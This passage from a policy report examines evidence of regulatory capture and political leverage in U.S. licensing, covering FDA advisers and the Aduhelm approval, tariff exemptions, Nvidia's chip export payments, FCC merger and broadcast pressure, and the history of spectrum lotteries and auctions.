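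In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners approved more applications from the firms that later hired them, and that the extra patents tended to be of lower quality. Patent examiners work under different rules from drug reviewers, so the result does not carry over directly. But it makes the concern about reviewers' later jobs more credible, and researchers could test for the effect at the FDA by comparing reviewers' recommendations in a similar way.

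Commissioners also take jobs at companies they have regulated. In January 2011 the FCC approved the cable company Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal by four votes to one. Meredith Baker voted for the merger, which would have passed without her vote, and announced in May that she was leaving for a senior job at Comcast. Carpenter and Moss cite her departure as a case where capture is plausible but unproven.

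The FDA's outside advisers usually work at universities and hospitals, and many have financial ties to drug companies. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied how these ties relate to the advisers' votes. She collected more than 15,000 votes cast by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011.

Members with ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties, with odds 1.49 times as high. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, a member with such ties would have a chance of about 60%. For members who had served on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high, or a chance of about 83% on the same assumption. Members who also had ties to the company's competitors did not vote detectably differently from members with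 no ties.

Money may have made some advisers more favourable, but the company may also have chosen experts who already liked its drug. Either way, the FDA got less independent advice. The finding about ties to competitors suggests that banning all advisers with any industry income would exclude many who showed no detectable bias.

The biased votes may rarely have decided the outcome. In an earlier study of meetings from 2001 to 2004, Peter Lurie and colleagues removed the votes of members with conflicts of interest and found that the majority would not have changed at any meeting.

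Rules about existing ties don't cover payments that come later. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a review of research on industry influence, cites an investigation of 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on drug approvals. Drug companies later paid 66 of them. Some advisers may have expected this money when they voted. But drug companies and the FDA both seek out leading specialists, so many of these doctors might have been paid anyway.

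### The approval of Aduhelm

The FDA's dealings with Biogen over the company's Alzheimer's drug, Aduhelm, are unusually well documented. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an early analysis suggested that the drug would fail. After analysing more data, Biogen concluded that a high dose had slightly slowed patients' decline in one trial. The other trial showed no benefit.

In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the positive trial of Aduhelm could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three of the advisers resigned in protest. The agency relied on evidence that Aduhelm removed deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain, which it considered reasonably likely to help patients.

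*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, a December 2022 report by the staff of two House committees, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. It also found that the FDA had not kept records of all its contacts with the company. FDA staff worked with Biogen for months on a joint briefing document for the advisory committee, although the agency's statisticians disagreed with the document's favourable view of the evidence. The FDA assessed Aduhelm under its ordinary standard for nine months, then switched to an easier one and approved the drug about three weeks later.

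Biogen had tested Aduhelm only in people at an early stage of Alzheimer's, but the FDA first approved it for anyone with the disease, then narrowed the approval a month later. The agency defended its decision as a scientific judgement and said that frequent contact with companies was part of its job.

The joint document is the most troubling detail. The advisory committee was supposed to give an independent opinion, but the FDA briefed it with a text that the applicant had helped to write. This shows Biogen had exceptional access. The change of standard so late in the review also suggests that some officials were looking for a way to approve the drug.

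However, Carpenter's theory can explain much of this without capture. It predicts quick approval for the first drug of its kind when organised patients are waiting. The FDA had not approved a new Alzheimer's drug since 2003, and the Alzheimer's Association, a large patient group, campaigned for Aduhelm. But the association had received money from Biogen, so it is hard to separate the patients' influence from the company's.

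Aduhelm's approval did not lead to wide use. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, agreed to pay for the drug only for patients in clinical trials. Biogen announced in 2024 that it was abandoning the drug. AI Now describes doctors and insurers as a second line of defence when the FDA's review is not strict enough. An AI developer might not face a comparable buyer that could refuse to pay after a regulator's approval.

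### Telephone calls to the head of BIS

The evidence about influence on export licences comes mostly from press reports. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg, in a report carried by Transport Topics, that when companies complained about delays, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told them to call him to get a licence approved. The Commerce Department declined to comment. According to the report, Kessler's predecessors had rarely become involved in individual applications. Under the regulations, the head of BIS decides appeals but has no defined role in a licence decision before that.

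MarineLink's *US Commerce Disorganization Stalls Thousands of Export Approvals* (2025), a Reuters article, says that Kessler urged employees soon after taking office to limit their communications with companies, and later asked them to record all meetings on a spreadsheet. On their own, these instructions could reduce improper influence, because a superior could see who had met whom.

If both reports are accurate, the instructions may also have made personal access to Kessler more valuable. A large chip company can probably reach the head of BIS by phone, while a small sensor manufacturer may not know anyone who can. Companies in FCC merger cases usually have to file public notes of such conversations, but BIS applicants do not, so outsiders cannot learn who called or what they discussed.

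Neither report identifies an application that Kessler approved because of a call and would otherwise have refused. Some calls may only have released routine applications that were stuck, though that would still be unfair to companies that could not reach him. The reports are evidence of unequal access, but they are not enough to show capture.

### Donations and tariff exemptions

Much stronger evidence comes from tariff exemptions, another system of individual permissions. From 2018 the first Trump administration imposed new tariffs on most imports from China, and companies could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt particular products. Officials were supposed to consider whether a tariff would cause serious harm, whether the product was available elsewhere, and whether it was important to China's industrial plans. They decided each request with little outside oversight.

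*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,015 of these requests, all from publicly traded companies or their subsidiaries. Officials had approved 1,022 of them, or 14.6%. The study compared the results with the companies' lobbying spending and with donations by their political action committees, which collect money from employees and pass it to candidates. To reduce the chance that companies had donated because of the tariffs, it used figures from the 2016 election, two years before the tariffs began.

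Donors to the Republicans, who controlled the administration, did better, and donors to the Democrats did worse. The researchers reported the effect of raising each kind of spending by one standard deviation, which measures how much companies typically differed in that spending.

| Increase in spending | Change in the chance of approval | Approval rate, starting from 14.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to Republicans | +3.9 percentage points | about 18.5% |
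| Donations to Democrats | −3.4 percentage points | about 11.2% |
| Lobbying | +2.2 percentage points | about 16.8% |

The results for donations are hard to explain by firms giving officials useful information. A lobbyist might help an official understand why a factory cannot replace a Chinese part, but a donation to a Democrat does not. The stated criteria also mattered a great deal, so the process was only partly political.

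Donors might have differed from other companies in ways that affected the decisions, so Fotak and colleagues repeated the analysis while allowing for each company's home state, number of employees and exposure to political risk. They also left out strongly Republican states and, separately, the industries that gave most to Republicans. The donation results held up, but the lobbying result was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for differences between states, so it deserves less confidence.

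The researchers then looked at a second programme, for exemptions from tariffs on steel and aluminium. The Commerce Department ran it, and BIS decided the requests. The department published the requests and invited comments, and an Inspector General oversaw its work. Among 14,671 requests, neither donations nor lobbying was related to approval.

This comparison suggests that openness and oversight reduce favouritism, though the programmes differed in other ways. Officials approved about 89% of the steel and aluminium requests, which left less room for favouritism. Donations are also only one route to influence. In October 2019 the department's Inspector General warned that undocumented conversations with interested companies gave the appearance of improper influence over the steel and aluminium decisions. For the Chinese tariffs, an official review quoted by Public Citizen, a campaign group,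 found that the Trade Representative's office had not fully documented its procedures and that its case files were inconsistent.

The study covers only large companies under one administration, as its authors acknowledge in a summary for the Cato Institute. It also doesn't fit the usual idea of capture well, because companies that donated in 2016 could hardly have been trying to buy exemptions from tariffs that did not yet exist. The more natural explanation is that officeholders rewarded their supporters and punished their opponents. Political leaders can also use the power to grant exemptions to extract favours from companies.

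### Capture, access or familiarity?

The table sorts the evidence by what it can support.

| Evidence | Best interpretation | What is missing for proof of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Miami Channel 10 | Corruption in one case, with wider private lobbying | A repeated shift towards the industry |
| FCC limits on pay-cable | Closest to capture | Proof that lobbying caused the rules |
| FDA fees | Access to the agency's planning | An effect on approvals |
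| FDA reviewers' later jobs | A possible motive | Evidence that they were more lenient |
| FDA advisers' votes | Bias towards one company | Proof that payment caused it, and that it changed decisions |
| Faster reviews for experienced drug companies | Capture or Carpenter's neutral agency | A comparison of equally experienced companies |
| Aduhelm | Exceptional access, combined with pressure from patients | A way to separate the two |
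| Calls to the head of BIS | Unequal access | A decision that changed |
| Tariff exemptions | Political favouritism | Intent by the companies |

No study of individual licences at the three agencies meets all of Carpenter and Moss's conditions. This is fairly reassuring for drugs, because researchers have had decades of public records to search, but it means very little for export licences, because BIS publishes neither the applicants' names nor the results. Fotak and colleagues could compare tariff decisions with donations only because the government published both for those decisions.

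If BIS released the same information to researchers after a delay, the researchers could match it with public records of donations and lobbying. They would also need to compare companies with similar experience and products, since BIS may deal faster with exporters it knows well. Congressional staff could already start on a small scale, using the yearly reports on sales to listed companies in China.

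## What happens when political leaders use licences as leverage?

The tariff exemptions suggested that officeholders, as well as companies, can use a licensing system to their own advantage. In 1987 the legal scholar Fred McChesney described a version of this as "rent extraction", in which politicians threaten to impose a cost on companies and the companies pay them not to.

Political leverage is easy to confuse with regulatory capture, because in both cases a company gives something and then receives its licence. A captured regulator grants a licence that an impartial official would have refused, while a political leader using leverage may demand something for a licence that an impartial official would have granted without asking for anything. Some deals contain elements of both, for instance when a company lobbies for a licence it should not have and the officeholder demands something in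 return.

### How a licence becomes a bargaining tool

An officeholder gains leverage in four steps:

1. Congress sets a vague standard, so an official can give a respectable reason for either answer.
2. The permission is worth a great deal, and the company cannot do the business without it.
3. No binding deadline forces a decision, so the official can hurt the company just by waiting.
4. The company has no appeal that would produce an answer in time to be useful.

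Suppose a licence would earn a company $100 million a year for five years, and an official wants a favour before granting it. The company could sue, but the case would take two years and the company would have an even chance of winning. Suing is worth $150 million, which is half the profit from the remaining three years. Getting the licence now is worth $500 million, so the company would do better to agree to any favour costing less than $350 million, even if it believes the demand is illegal. If a court ruled within six months and the company had a 90% chance of winning, suing would be worth $405 million, and the company would pay at most $95 million.

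An official may never have to ask for a favour. Once one company has won approval after pleasing the president, others can work out that they should try the same. This makes leverage hard to prove, since there may be no message for an investigator to find.

Political control of licensing can be legitimate. Voters elect presidents partly to change policy on trade or drug prices, and Congress writes broad standards partly to allow such changes. A licence condition is easier to defend if it serves the purpose for which Congress required the licence and applies to every company in the same position, and much harder to defend if it benefits the officeholder personally or punishes a critic.

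### Nvidia's licences for China

Until April 2025, Nvidia could sell its H20 chip to China without a licence, because it had designed the chip to fall below BIS's performance limits. That month the government told the company it needed one. Nvidia warned investors it could lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments. Three months later the government assured Nvidia it could resume shipments, as Becher reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025).

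In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. President Trump said he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

The payment is hard to explain as a security measure. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell in April, giving the Treasury 15% of the revenue did not make it safer in August. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued that selling China a weaker chip would keep its developers dependent on American technology, and he linked the decision to allow the sales to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. A president can lawfully make judgements like these, since the export statute covers foreign policy as well as security, but neither reason explains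 why Nvidia had to pay.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists the H20 restriction among the year's achievements and says that the Biden administration had left the chip uncontrolled. The list does not mention that the government agreed to license the chip a few months after restricting it.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance by BIS's measure. This time he wrote that 25% would go to the United States, according to the news site ArcaMax. BIS's January 2026 rule put the decision into effect by moving the H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

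The government also changed how it collected the money. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, described the arrangement in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Nvidia ships chips made in Taiwan to the United States for a security review, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they arrive. BIS then licenses their export to China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the tariff applied to the full sale price, the government would have collected about $600 million.

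### Was the charge legal?

The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The government may charge exporters for a service, but in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbour tax on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo, which had little to do with the cost of running the harbour. A 15% share of revenue has the same weakness. The Export Control Reform Act also prohibits any fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a licence application.

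Nvidia's agreement to pay would be a weak defence for the administration, because the company could not export the chips without the government's permission. In August 2025 the White House said that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details.

The 25% tariff has a better legal basis. Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president act against imports that threaten national security. The government charges the tariff when the chips enter the country, so it can say that it is taxing an import. Wyden and Neal called it an apparent "unconstitutional export tax" under another name. The exemptions in the tariff order strengthen their argument. They cover chips for American data centres, among other uses, so importers pay the tariff on a chip bound for China but not on the same chip bound for an American data centre.

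A court might never decide the question. Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff, but it wanted the licences and could have lost the sales by winning. As in the example above, the company has a stronger interest in paying than in finding out whether it had to pay. A rival or a member of Congress would struggle to show the direct injury that federal courts require.

### Policy, lobbying or payment?

The administration defends the H200 decision as ordinary regulation. The Commerce Department said the decision follows a published rule with added security requirements, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia said its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Publishing the rule was an improvement on the unpublished 15% agreement, because other chip makers could at least read the terms.

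Many legislators opposed the policy. At a January 2026 hearing, members of both parties and expert witnesses warned that the chips could strengthen China's military (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*, 2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee then voted 42 to 2 for a bill to require licences for certain chip exports (Roll Call, 2026). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post complaining that the bill would limit Trump's ability to position the country against China. Many Republicans supported the bill, so the dispute was not only partisan. But a president can pursue an unpopular export policy without abusing the licensing power.

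There is also evidence that the administration treats export controls as something to bargain with. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule extending its restrictions on listed companies to companies at least half-owned by them, then suspended it within two months because of trade talks with China. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a wider shift towards using the controls as a foreign policy tool. In these talks the government used its power over licences to bargain with China, and American companies bore some of the cost. That may be bad policy, but the 2018 Act allows it.

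The way BIS handled the H200 applications is more troubling. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve the sales faster. Many other exporters to China were waiting half a year or longer. Kessler may have been carrying out the president's stated policy, but the pressure makes it harder to trust that staff examined each buyer properly. About 31% of the chips that BIS approved for China by May 2026 were for four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

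Wyden and Neal also say that Huang and Nvidia directed at least $26 million towards Trump's personal priorities, such as a new White House ballroom, before the H200 decision. A donation to a president's favourite project benefits him more directly than the 25% tariff, which goes to the Treasury, even if the building belongs to the public. Their letter does not show that Trump asked for the money in return for licences. Huang had lobbied for months with arguments that some officials accepted on their merits, and those officials might have reached the same decision without any donation.

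By November 2026 the arrangement had largely stopped working. Beijing had restricted H200 imports, and around 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong. Huang resigned that month amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. His interim successor, Colette Kress, did not tell investors why Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China.

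On 16 November BIS tightened its rules on Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. The same day, Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid damaging relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The Commerce and Justice departments said Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024. Lutnick has since agreed to testify to Congress about Nvidia, according to The National's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick agrees to testify before Congress on Nvidia* (2026).

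The change in chip policy was probably lawful, whatever its merits, but the 15% payment probably was not. The payment is a clear case of leverage because the government took a share of a company's sales in return for permission. The public record is not enough to determine whether donations influenced the H200 licences. One reason is that the export law keeps licensing information secret, though even complete licence files might not contain the answer.

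### Broadcast licences and favourable coverage

A president can want kinder news coverage from a broadcaster but not from a chip maker. In September 1972, while the *Washington Post* was investigating the Watergate burglary, President Nixon told aides in a recorded conversation that the paper would have serious problems. He pointed out that its parent company had a television station whose licence needed renewal. Around the end of that year, four groups, some of whose members had ties to Nixon, challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations.

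The company kept both stations, but Katharine Graham, the *Post*'s publisher, later put its legal costs at over $1 million. Although nobody has proved that the White House organised the challenges, the episode shows how a licence can expose a newspaper to pressure through another part of its owner's business, even when the FCC does nothing improper.

Congress has since made renewals much safer for broadcasters, so the FCC now has more leverage when a company wants to buy or sell stations. In 2024 the film company Skydance agreed to merge with Paramount, the owner of CBS. Trump sued CBS that October over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the presidential election. Many lawyers considered the case weak, but Paramount settled it in July 2025 for $16 million, mostly for Trump's future presidential library, while the FCC was still reviewing the merger.

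The FCC approved the merger about three weeks later, by two votes to one. The review had taken around ten months, against an informal target of 180 days. Skydance promised to have no diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and to appoint an ombudsman for complaints of bias at CBS. Brendan Carr, whom Trump had made chairman of the FCC in January, welcomed these promises as a way to restore trust in the news. Both Carr and Paramount said the settlement had nothing to do with the merger. Anna Gomez, the dissenting commissioner, called the outcome a capitulation that threatened press freedom.

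The FCC had imposed conditions on media mergers for decades, including rules on local news and on how Comcast treated rival online services. An ombudsman for bias is different because it concerns a network's editorial judgement, and the Communications Act forbids the FCC from censoring broadcasts. Skydance offered the condition itself, but it was waiting for the FCC's permission, so the offer is not strong evidence of a free choice. The same applies to Nvidia's promise of 15%.

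The condition on diversity programmes went beyond broadcasting. In May 2025 the FCC approved Verizon's $20 billion purchase of Frontier, another telecoms company, a day after Verizon said it was ending its diversity programmes. Carr had said that companies seeking merger approval should drop such programmes, which he regards as unlawful discrimination. Because he said this publicly and applied it to several companies, it looks more like a policy than a private favour. But the FCC never adopted it as a general rule, which a company could have challenged in court without putting its merger at risk.

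### Threats to station licences

In September 2025, Carr criticised remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. On a podcast, Carr said the matter could be handled "the easy way or the hard way" and urged local stations to stop carrying Kimmel's show. Within hours Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates, said it would drop the show. Nexstar was seeking FCC approval to buy the broadcaster Tegna for $6.2 billion. ABC suspended the show the same day and brought it back within a week.

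Nexstar said that it had acted independently of the FCC. Carr denied threatening anyone's licence over Kimmel and said that Disney, ABC's owner, had made a business decision. He also argued that broadcasters use public airwaves and owe duties to the public that cable channels and podcasts do not, and that local stations should be free to reject national programmes. Broadcasters do have these public duties. But Carr had publicly told stations what he wanted, and Nexstar, which needed his approval for a pending merger, complied.

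The Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. Courts consider an official's words, regulatory power and apparent threats, so they do not need to find an explicit demand. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee that oversees the FCC, compared Carr's words to a gangster's. Nexstar had little reason to sue, and FCC staff approved its purchase of Tegna in March 2026, after Trump publicly supported the deal.

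The pressure continued in 2026. In March, Carr warned stations that were broadcasting what he called hoaxes and news distortions to change course before their licences came up for renewal. He posted the warning alongside a complaint by Trump about coverage of the war with Iran. In April, the FCC ordered Disney to apply to renew the licences of ABC's eight stations years before they were due to expire. It cited an investigation into Disney's diversity practices. Trump had demanded Kimmel's dismissal the day before, over a joke about the first lady.

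The FCC would find it hard to carry out a threat to refuse renewal. It must hold a hearing first, and a court can review the decision. Its policy against news distortion requires evidence that a broadcaster deliberately misled the public, so a slanted or mistaken report is not enough. Ajit Pai, the FCC chairman in Trump's first term, said in 2017 that the agency could not revoke a licence over the content of a particular newscast. The law had not changed when Carr took over, but companies had to account for a much greater risk of investigation.

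Carr's supporters point out that Democrats have used the same tools. In 2018 a group of senators asked the FCC to investigate the conservative broadcaster Sinclair over its news coverage, and Pai refused. Activists later challenged the licence of a Fox station in Philadelphia because of the network's false claims about the 2020 election. In January 2025 the outgoing Democratic chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, dismissed that challenge together with complaints against ABC, CBS and NBC stations. Within days Carr revived the other three but not the Fox challenge. The Fox case raised somewhat different legal questions, but treating them differently makes it harder to believe he was applying a neutral standard.

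The Kimmel episode is the strongest evidence of abuse in broadcasting, because Carr publicly linked his regulatory power to a particular person's speech. The Paramount approval is more doubtful, since its timing is suspicious and the president benefited from the settlement, but nobody has published evidence that the FCC made payment a condition of approval. Presidents may appoint chairmen who share their views on media policy, but they have a much weaker claim to influence what stations broadcast about them.

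### Priority vouchers at the FDA

In June 2025 the FDA announced a "national priority voucher", promising drug companies that receive one a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. For a drug that will sell $1.2 billion a year, starting sales nine months earlier could bring in about $900 million. The FDA can therefore give a company something very valuable without changing its standard for approval.

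The agency said it would choose drugs that address a public health crisis, offer an innovative cure, meet a large unmet need or move manufacturing to the United States. It later emphasised affordability too. These criteria give officials wide discretion, because most companies could argue that their drug meets at least one of them. They also go beyond safety and effectiveness, the legal tests for approval.

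The first nine vouchers, issued in October 2025, went to projects including treatments for pancreatic cancer and a rare form of deafness, and a plan to make the anaesthetic ketamine in the United States. One of the nine was for a fertility drug from EMD Serono, which announced a drug-pricing deal with the White House the same day. In November, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk received vouchers for weight-loss drugs on the day they announced their own pricing deals.

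The FDA has worked quickly on some of these applications. In April 2026 it approved Lilly's weight-loss pill, orforglipron, about 50 days after the company filed. The agency says it saves time by examining manufacturing data and draft labels before the final application arrives, and by having specialists discuss the evidence together instead of passing it from office to office. It also says a review can take longer if the data are incomplete.

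Critics doubt that Congress gave the FDA the power to create the programme. Congress created an older voucher in 2007 to reward companies that develop treatments for neglected diseases, and it wrote the conditions into law. A company can earn that voucher by meeting those conditions, but to get the new one it must also persuade officials that its drug is a national priority. Press reports described staff worries about the programme's legality and the role of senior political appointees in decisions. A shorter deadline could also make reviewers hurry, which probably explains the safety problems that Cohen and colleagues found.

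The FDA replied that its scientific standards had not changed. One refusal supports this claim. In February 2026 the agency declined to approve bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, even though the drug had a voucher. But the FDA has a limited number of experienced reviewers, and if it moves them to priority drugs, patients may wait longer for other treatments.

The price deals are leverage because the government appears to have offered faster review to companies that did what the president wanted. Unlike the Paramount settlement, they may also benefit the public, because patients pay less. Trump campaigned on lower drug prices, and faster review is a fairly mild reward. The main objection is that Congress gave the FDA its power over drug companies for a different purpose, and a later president could use faster review to reward donors.

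The timing of the announcements does not prove that the companies bought their vouchers. Orforglipron could plausibly have qualified without a price deal, since obesity is common and a pill is easier to distribute than an injection. The FDA has named the winners but has not published the unsuccessful applications or how it ranked them, so outsiders cannot check whether a company with an equally useful drug and no price deal would have received the same treatment.

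## Which reforms reduced these failures, and what did they cost?

Most reforms before the FDA's vouchers reduced officials' discretion. Congress replaced the FCC's comparative hearings with lotteries and then auctions, and it tied the FDA's funding to time limits for reviewing drugs. BIS exempted some exports from individual licences. These reforms generally made decisions faster, but most also created new problems. The vouchers added discretion by letting officials decide whose drug to review first.

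### Coase's case for selling spectrum

For most of the twentieth century, the FCC charged nothing for spectrum licences, and a company that won one in a comparative hearing could later sell the station at a large profit. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that users should be able to buy and sell rights to frequencies. Leo Herzel, a law student, had made a similar proposal in 1951.

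Defenders of licensing usually argued that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. Coase replied that land and labour are scarce too, and buyers normally bid for them. In his view, stations interfered with each other because nobody owned the frequencies, just as farmers would ruin each other's crops if anyone could plant in any field. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023) quotes a passage in which Coase asked why the FCC should decide whether the police, a taxi service, an oil company or a film studio gets a frequency. He thought prices would be especially useful for choosing among such different uses.

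Coase also expected trade to correct a poor initial assignment of frequencies. If a frequency is worth $1 million to a taxi company and $3 million to a telephone company, both gain from a sale at $2 million. The telephone company ends up with the frequency even if the government first gave it to the taxi company.

Congress did not authorise spectrum auctions until 1993. Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* gives four reasons for the long delay, including regulators' interest in influencing broadcasting. Comparative hearings gave them that influence, and auctions would have removed much of it.

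### The cellular lotteries

In 1981 Congress allowed the FCC to award licences by lottery, and the FCC adopted lottery rules for cellular telephone licences in 1984. Licences for the 30 largest markets had already gone through other procedures. The next group of markets attracted about 20 applicants each, more than the FCC could handle, according to a history published by Ericsson, which made equipment for the networks.

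Lotteries were faster than hearings and gave every eligible applicant the same chance, which left officials no way to favour a friend. But applications were cheap and licences were valuable, so the lotteries attracted speculators. The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences, many from people who did not plan to run a telephone network. In 1989 one group won the licence for Cape Cod and sold it to Southwestern Bell for about $41 million.

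The speculation also wasted money. Suppose a licence is worth $10 million and an application costs $1,000. Entering is worthwhile until there are 10,000 applicants, when each one's chance of winning is worth only the $1,000 spent on applying. Together they would have spent $10 million on applications, as much as the licence is worth. In 1993 the economists Thomas Hazlett and Robert Michaels studied this kind of waste in the cellular lotteries.

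Some applicants tried to remove the risk of losing. Ericsson's history describes two applicants who called a meeting at a New York law firm the day before a draw. They valued each market at $10 per inhabitant, so a city of 500,000 people was worth $5 million. With five companies competing for it, each company's chance was worth $1 million, and they could settle among themselves without waiting for the draw.

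The FCC banned partial settlements between applicants, but speculators found ways around the ban. The Cellular Corp. prepared thousands of rural applications in 1988 and early 1989, and applicants connected with it agreed to share the risk. An administrative law judge dismissed some of these applications as part of "a massive scam", according to RCR Wireless' *FCC Grants RSA Permits Once Called Lottery Scam*. The FCC later reversed that decision and granted 19 of them. The agency had drawn winners for every rural market by 1991, but was still rejecting appeals from unsuccessful applicants in 2002 (FCC, 2002).

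Resale moved many licences to companies that wanted to run networks, as Coase had predicted. However, the lottery winners kept the proceeds, and the telephone companies had to assemble their networks one market at a time.

### Auctions

The FCC held its first spectrum auction in July 1994. In the FCC's main auction format, companies bid on many licences at once, in rounds, until nobody raises a bid. A company can therefore see roughly what the licences for a regional network will cost while it can still change its plans.

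The table uses average times from a letter by the FCC and early revenue from the Congressional Budget Office.

| Method | Average time to award a licence | Price paid to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative hearing | 720 days | None |
| Lottery | 412 days | None |
| Auction | 233 days | $8.0 billion in total, 1994 to 1996 |

Spectrum auction revenue far exceeded nearly all forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office expected the auctions that Congress authorised in 1993 to raise $27 billion by 2002.

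The average times are only roughly comparable. The FCC calculated them while defending its own programme to Congress, and it had used the three methods for different kinds of licence, so some of the gap may come from simpler applications. But an auction took less than a third as long as a hearing on average, and the Congressional Budget Office also judged auctions faster and cheaper than the other two methods.

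The worst new problem came from Congress's attempt to help small companies compete with the large telephone companies. To do this, the FCC gave special terms in some auctions to "designated entities", a category that includes small businesses. By 1997, designated entities made up 484 of the 608 winners, according to RCR Wireless' *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*.

One of these companies, NextWave, won $4.7 billion of licences with a very low down payment and a promise to pay the rest in instalments, but then failed to pay. According to Silicon Flatirons (2018), a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado, the FCC took the licences back and auctioned them again. The buyers included companies that AT&T and Cingular mostly owned, so the large operators could use the terms meant for small ones. After almost ten years of litigation, the Supreme Court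 held that bankruptcy law protected NextWave, which got its licences back.

The FCC had in effect become a lender. A company that bids on credit can keep the licence if its value rises and default if it falls, so it has less reason to bid carefully. Demanding cash solves that problem but makes it harder for small companies to take part.

A government that sells licences may also care too much about revenue. *A Welfare Analysis of Spectrum Allocation Policies* (Hazlett and Muñoz, 2006) points out that rules favouring a monopoly make a licence more valuable and leave the public worse off. If the FCC sold only one mobile licence in each city, the winner would bid more and then charge its customers more.

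Auctions also left the FCC with its power over later sales, such as those to Skydance and Nexstar.

### Why an auction cannot judge safety

An auction works for spectrum because only one company can use a given channel in a given place. The main drawback of giving it to one company is that another must go without, and the losing bids show roughly how much the channel was worth to the others. Stations could also interfere with their neighbours, so FCC engineers set limits on power and coverage before the bidding starts.

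Drug approval differs from spectrum licensing because the FDA can approve more than one heart drug, so it has no scarce slot to auction. It has to find out whether each drug works and whom it might harm, and a bid reveals almost nothing about that. Suppose two companies each expect to earn $500 million from a new pill. Both would be willing to bid up to that amount, even if one pill is safe and the other causes liver failure in one patient in 2,000, a harm doctors will not discover for years.

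If export permissions were auctioned, the highest bidder might be the most dangerous one. A foreign weapons laboratory might outbid a hospital for an advanced chip, and the people its weapons would threaten have no part in the auction. Officials could still sell a limited number of permissions, but they would first have to decide which buyers were safe enough to bid.

### Review deadlines for drugs

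Congress therefore kept safety decisions at the FDA and tried to make them faster. The FDA's time goals date from the 1992 law that introduced industry fees to pay for more reviewers. The agency aimed to review 90% of ordinary new drugs within 12 months and 90% of priority drugs within six. The ordinary limit fell to ten months in 1997. If the FDA missed its goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars for staff.

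The FDA's average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The average can exceed the deadline because the FDA can meet the deadline by refusing a drug, and the company may then need another round of review. The FDA got deadlines and additional reviewers at the same time, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the deadlines.

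Review deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA objected that it could not reproduce their numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, added that the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

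Carpenter accepted that the data contained errors, corrected them and added newer figures. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* gives the results for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later left the market or received a black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, compared with 5% of the other 226. These percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the comparison considerably. Throckmorton's "vast majority" is also hard to reconcile with 88 drugs out of 314, which suggests the two sides were sorting approvals differently.

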